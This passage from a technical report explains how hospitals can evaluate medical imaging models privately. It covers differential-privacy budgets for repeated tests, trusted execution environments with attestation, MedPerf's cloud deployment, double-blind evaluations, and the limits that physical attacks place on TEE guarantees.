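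### How monthly tests spend the budget

If a hospital monitors a model by testing it on the same patients every month at an ε of 1, the total ε after a year is 12. An output can then be about 163,000 times as likely with a patient's record as without it, so the privacy guarantee is very weak.

To keep the year's total at 1, the hospital has to give each test a twelfth of the budget, which makes the noise 12 times as large. The noise scale rises from 400 to 4,800 for DPAUC with 100 thresholds, and from 12 to 144 for the 12-layer histogram. Testing several models on the same patients uses up the budget in the same way. A cross-site matrix for ten hospitals has 11 models, so each patient's data would go into 11 releases in a single run.

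Sun and colleagues suggest using a stronger composition rule, under which total privacy loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of releases. The rule helps only when there are many releases, each with a small budget. For 120 monthly tests at an ε of 0.1 each, adding the budgets gives a total ε of 12, while a standard version of the rule gives about 6.5 with a δ of 0.00001. For 12 tests at an ε of 1 each, the rule gives no improvement over addition.

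Using new patients each month avoids the problem, because each patient's record goes into only one release. But the test sets are smaller. A hospital with 1,200 suitable patients a year would have about 100 a month, and the same noise would distort those results much more. The hospital also has to track people rather than visits, since someone admitted in both March and June would otherwise count against the privacy budget twice. If the AUC falls, the hospital can't immediately tell whether the model has got worse or the new patients are harder to diagnose.

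Testing less often is usually the easier choice. A quarterly test of 300 new patients has three times as many patients as a monthly one, at the same ε per patient. The hospital can still run the model every day for its own staff, because only results released outside the hospital use the privacy budget. It could release a new figure after a model update or scanner change, and otherwise repeat the last noisy figure, which uses no more of the budget.

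If only the diagnoses need protection, the hospital can flip some of them once, keep the flipped set and test any number of models against it. Sun and colleagues point out that the extra tests use no more of the privacy budget for the labels. However, the errors are the same in every test, so repeating the test doesn't average them out. Each new model also exposes another set of prediction scores.

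## Evaluation inside protected hardware

Encryption usually protects data in storage or in transit. To run a model on a scan, a computer normally has to decrypt both, and whoever controls the computer can then read them. Google's *Don't Trust, Verify* calls this a usually overlooked problem. FHAUC avoids it by calculating on encrypted counts, but running a whole neural network that way would be far slower.

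A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated area of a computer whose memory the processor encrypts, and it can prove what code it is running. It is unrelated to the trusted research environments in an earlier section. A hospital can send its records to a TEE and a model owner can send its weights, without either receiving the other's data.

### From start-up to result

Suppose a company wants to test its model on a hospital's scans. The hospital won't give the company the scans, and the company won't give the hospital the weights. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how a TEE can serve both sides. Applied to this case, it works like this:

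1. The operator of the machine starts the TEE. The processor creates a new key and uses it to encrypt everything the TEE holds in memory. The operator's own software can't read the key, and the processor destroys it when the TEE stops.
2. As each layer of software loads, from the firmware up to the test program, the system computes its hash. These hashes are the "measurement" of the code.
3. The processor signs a report containing the hashes. The signature depends on a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip, and the manufacturer's certificate shows that the chip is genuine. Producing and checking this report is called attestation.
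4. The hospital and the company each check the signature and compare the hashes with those of the software they agreed to. Each also supplies a random number that the report has to include, so nobody can pass off an old report as new.
5. If everything matches, each party sends the TEE the key to its own encrypted files.
6. The TEE decrypts the scans and the weights, runs the model and computes the results.
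7. It sends the agreed results to the agreed recipients and shuts down.

The report also contains a public key that the TEE created at start-up. The hospital uses this public key to set up the connection in step 5, so the hospital's own key goes to the software it has just checked rather than to another program on the same machine.

If the operator had added one line to copy the scans to an ordinary disk, the hash would be different and the hospital would withhold its key. But a matching hash proves only that the software is the agreed version, so someone still has to read that version to check that it doesn't copy the scans. Ideally the source code is public and anyone can rebuild the software from it and get the same hash, so that even one person who gets a different hash can expose a substitution.

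### Graphics processors and speed

Models that read scans usually need a graphics processor, so the protection has to cover it too. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a setup in which the main processor and the graphics processor encrypt the data that pass between them, and each produces its own attestation report.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this business. They ran language models on the same machine with the hardware protection on and off. The protection slowed a well-configured system by about 1 to 3 per cent and unadjusted standard software by 30 to 40 per cent. The delay came mainly from communication, because each instruction to the graphics processor took about 12 microseconds longer. The calculations were no slower.

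Protected hardware would probably slow medical image models only slightly. In the FeTS challenge, a model took about 75 seconds per patient on average. Even 300,000 extra-slow instructions would add less than four seconds to that. At the measured rate of about 10 gigabytes per second, a gigabyte of scans would load in a tenth of a second. These are rough estimates, because MedPerf uses an older NVIDIA processor than the one in the tests, and Asad and Grunseid didn't measure the time needed for start-up and attestation.

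### Hiding the model from the hospital

In ordinary federated evaluation, the hospital runs the model on its own computer and can copy the weights. A TEE lets the hospital test the model without ever having a readable copy. In an example from Google's *Securing ML models and Intellectual Property using Confidential Space*, one organisation runs another's model on its own data and gets the results without seeing the model.

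A trusted execution environment (TEE) could solve the main privacy problem of cross-site evaluation. In the three-hospital example, each hospital would send its encrypted local model and test records to the TEE, which would fill in all 12 cells of the matrix. No hospital would receive another's model, and no copies would remain on anyone's disk.

A hospital might still learn about the model from the results if it can choose a tiny test set. Suppose it submits one sick patient's record and gets back a Brier score of 0.04. The model's prediction score for that patient must be 0.80, because (1 − 0.80)² is 0.04. The hospital could repeat this with other patients to collect the scores it needs for membership inference. The test program should refuse very small test sets, and the model owner should limit the number of runs.

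### MedPerf on Google Cloud

In August 2026 MLCommons and Google Cloud launched a version of MedPerf that runs tests inside TEEs. According to Mitchell, it uses Google's A3 machines, which combine Intel's TDX protection for the main processor with NVIDIA's protection for an H100 graphics processor. The tests run in Confidential Space, a Google service for analysing several organisations' data together. Lugani and Narjala (2026) say in *Verifiable, private AI* that the service hides each party's data from the others and from Google, and that its design also prevents whoever operates the test program from seeing the data.

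The first use is in brain tumour research, as part of FeTS. Mitchell says the work involves researchers at Indiana University, Northwestern University and the University of Alberta, and tests models on private MRI scans from institutions in several countries. Trask and colleagues, who include Google and MLCommons staff, also report that MedPerf has evaluated encrypted medical imaging models in Confidential Space. Neither Mitchell nor Trask and colleagues say how many hospitals or patients have been involved, so it is hard to tell how far this has gone beyond a trial.

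Running every test on the same type of machine also avoids the container and graphics-processor problems that some hospitals had in the 2022 challenge. But faults may be harder to fix, because a TEE has to block remote logins and restrict outgoing messages, including log files.

### Do the records leave the hospital?

Mitchell says that neither the participants nor Google can see the patient data or the model code during a test, although each hospital still has its own records and each model owner its own model. The records may leave the hospital even if Google can't see them.

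Before the launch, MLCommons described MedPerf as "enforcing no transfer of medical data to perform the benchmarks". The new version almost certainly does transfer medical data. The A3 machines belong to Google, so a hospital's scans must be sent in encrypted form to Google's cloud before a model can run on them there.

Mitchell doesn't describe that step, but Google's general instructions for the service do. In Google Cloud's *Create your first Confidential Space environment*, a data owner encrypts a file containing a salary, uploads it to cloud storage, and keeps the encryption key in Google's own key-management service. A hospital that doesn't want to rely on Google's access controls would have to keep its key somewhere else.

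Google's *Use Confidential Space with protected resources* covers data that aren't stored with a cloud provider. In its fictional example, a maker of wearable devices shares health data with a sleep app. The device maker reviews the app's code, notes its hash and writes its own rules for checking the attestation report. This gives the data owner more control, but the data must still be sent to the trusted execution environment (TEE) for processing.

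The promise to hospitals has therefore changed from "the records stay here" to "nobody outside the TEE can read them". Some hospitals may have contracts or consent forms that allow evaluation on site but don't allow records to leave, even encrypted. Under the EDPB's draft guidelines, the GDPR probably still applies to the encrypted records if Google works only on the hospital's instructions, because the hospital can still identify the patients.

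A hospital could keep its records on site by running a trusted execution environment (TEE) on its own machine, as MLCommons' earlier proof of concept allowed. The hospital would need processors that support TEEs, and the model owner would have to accept that the hospital has physical access to the machine.

| | Ordinary MedPerf test | TEE at the hospital | TEE in the cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the records go | Stay at the hospital | Stay at the hospital | To the cloud, encrypted |
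| Can the hospital read the weights? | Yes | No, unless it breaks the protection | No |
| Who has physical access to the machine | Hospital | Hospital | Cloud operator |

### Approving code that is partly secret

Google DeepMind has tried the same design outside medicine. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a test in which the company wanted to hide a language model's weights and the evaluators wanted to hide their questions, because a model trained on the questions can get an inflated score. AVERI, an independent evaluation organisation, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unreleased prompts from MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested it with its own. The tests ran on an H100 in Google's cloud. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators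 could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses.

The hardest part was approving the code. Both sides are supposed to approve everything that runs in the TEE, but a company may want to keep some of its code secret as well as its weights. Trask and colleagues propose letting the company black out parts of the code while software checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. The list might include a function that adds two arrays of numbers, but none that can send data over a network. In the pilot, rewriting Gemini's code to fit such a list was too much work, so AVERI knowingly accepted that some of the code had not been inspected.

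Hospitals face the same question with MedPerf because, according to Mitchell, they can't see the model's code. If a hospital approves a hash of code that nobody it trusts has read, attestation proves only that the code hasn't changed. For a model with a standard design, the owner can publish the code and keep only the weights secret. For other models, the test program can run the secret code in the kind of restricted container that a cautious hospital would use on its own computers. The hospital then needs to inspect the test program and the container's restrictions, which are the same for every model.

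### Chip makers, cloud operators and physical attacks

Trask and colleagues argue that the cloud operator and the chip maker would have to collude to break a TEE's guarantees. In their pilot, however, Google owned the model, ran the cloud and provided the service that signed and verified the attestation report. If a hospital used Google's cloud to test another company's model, the model's owner would not also run the cloud. Outsiders also couldn't fully reproduce the TEE's operating system from its source code, because building it requires private signing keys.

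Intel now offers a separate service for checking attestation reports from Confidential Space, according to Lugani and Narjala. A hospital can use it instead of relying on Google's check, though Intel also makes the processor in MedPerf's machines. The hospital has to trust the chip maker either way, because the lowest layers of a processor's software are closed and nobody outside the company can rebuild them.

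In 2025, academic researchers published attacks that are a more serious challenge to the collusion argument. They showed that someone with physical access to a server and fairly cheap equipment could defeat the protection on recent Intel and AMD processors, and in some cases obtain the secret keys that chips use for attestation. With such a key, an attacker could make an ordinary computer pass for a TEE without the chip maker's help, and a hospital that checked the attestation report correctly would still send that computer its decryption key.

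The makers replied that their products are not designed to stop this kind of physical attack, and that whoever runs the machines has to secure them. Others have described the protection as broader. Trask and colleagues say a cloud provider couldn't recover the data even by physically inspecting the memory, and Asad and Grunseid include people with physical access among those the protection keeps out.

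In a well-guarded data centre, such an attack would probably require a dishonest insider, and most hospitals are more likely to lose records through an ordinary break-in to their own systems. Putting the TEE at the hospital leaves patients no worse off, because their records were already there, but the model owner must then rely on a machine that the hospital's staff can open.

### Filtering results inside the TEE

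A TEE hides the calculation, but exact results still reveal as much about test patients as they would from any other system. It is a better place to apply the release rules, though. The hospitals can put minimum counts, rounding and noise into the program they approve, and attestation lets each hospital confirm that the program will apply them before releasing any result. Noise also distorts the result less, because the program can add it once, to the final AUC, instead of to every hospital's counts. If the hospitals agree and have enough patients, the program can also report each hospital's AUC separately, with its own noise.

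The program can't easily enforce limits across several tests, because a TEE that deletes everything when it shuts down has no record of earlier releases. The program could save an encrypted log on the operator's disk, but the operator might give it an old copy next time. The hospital can keep the log instead. If each run needs a fresh key from the hospital, the hospital can refuse to send one when a new request overlaps too much with an earlier one or the privacy budget has run out.
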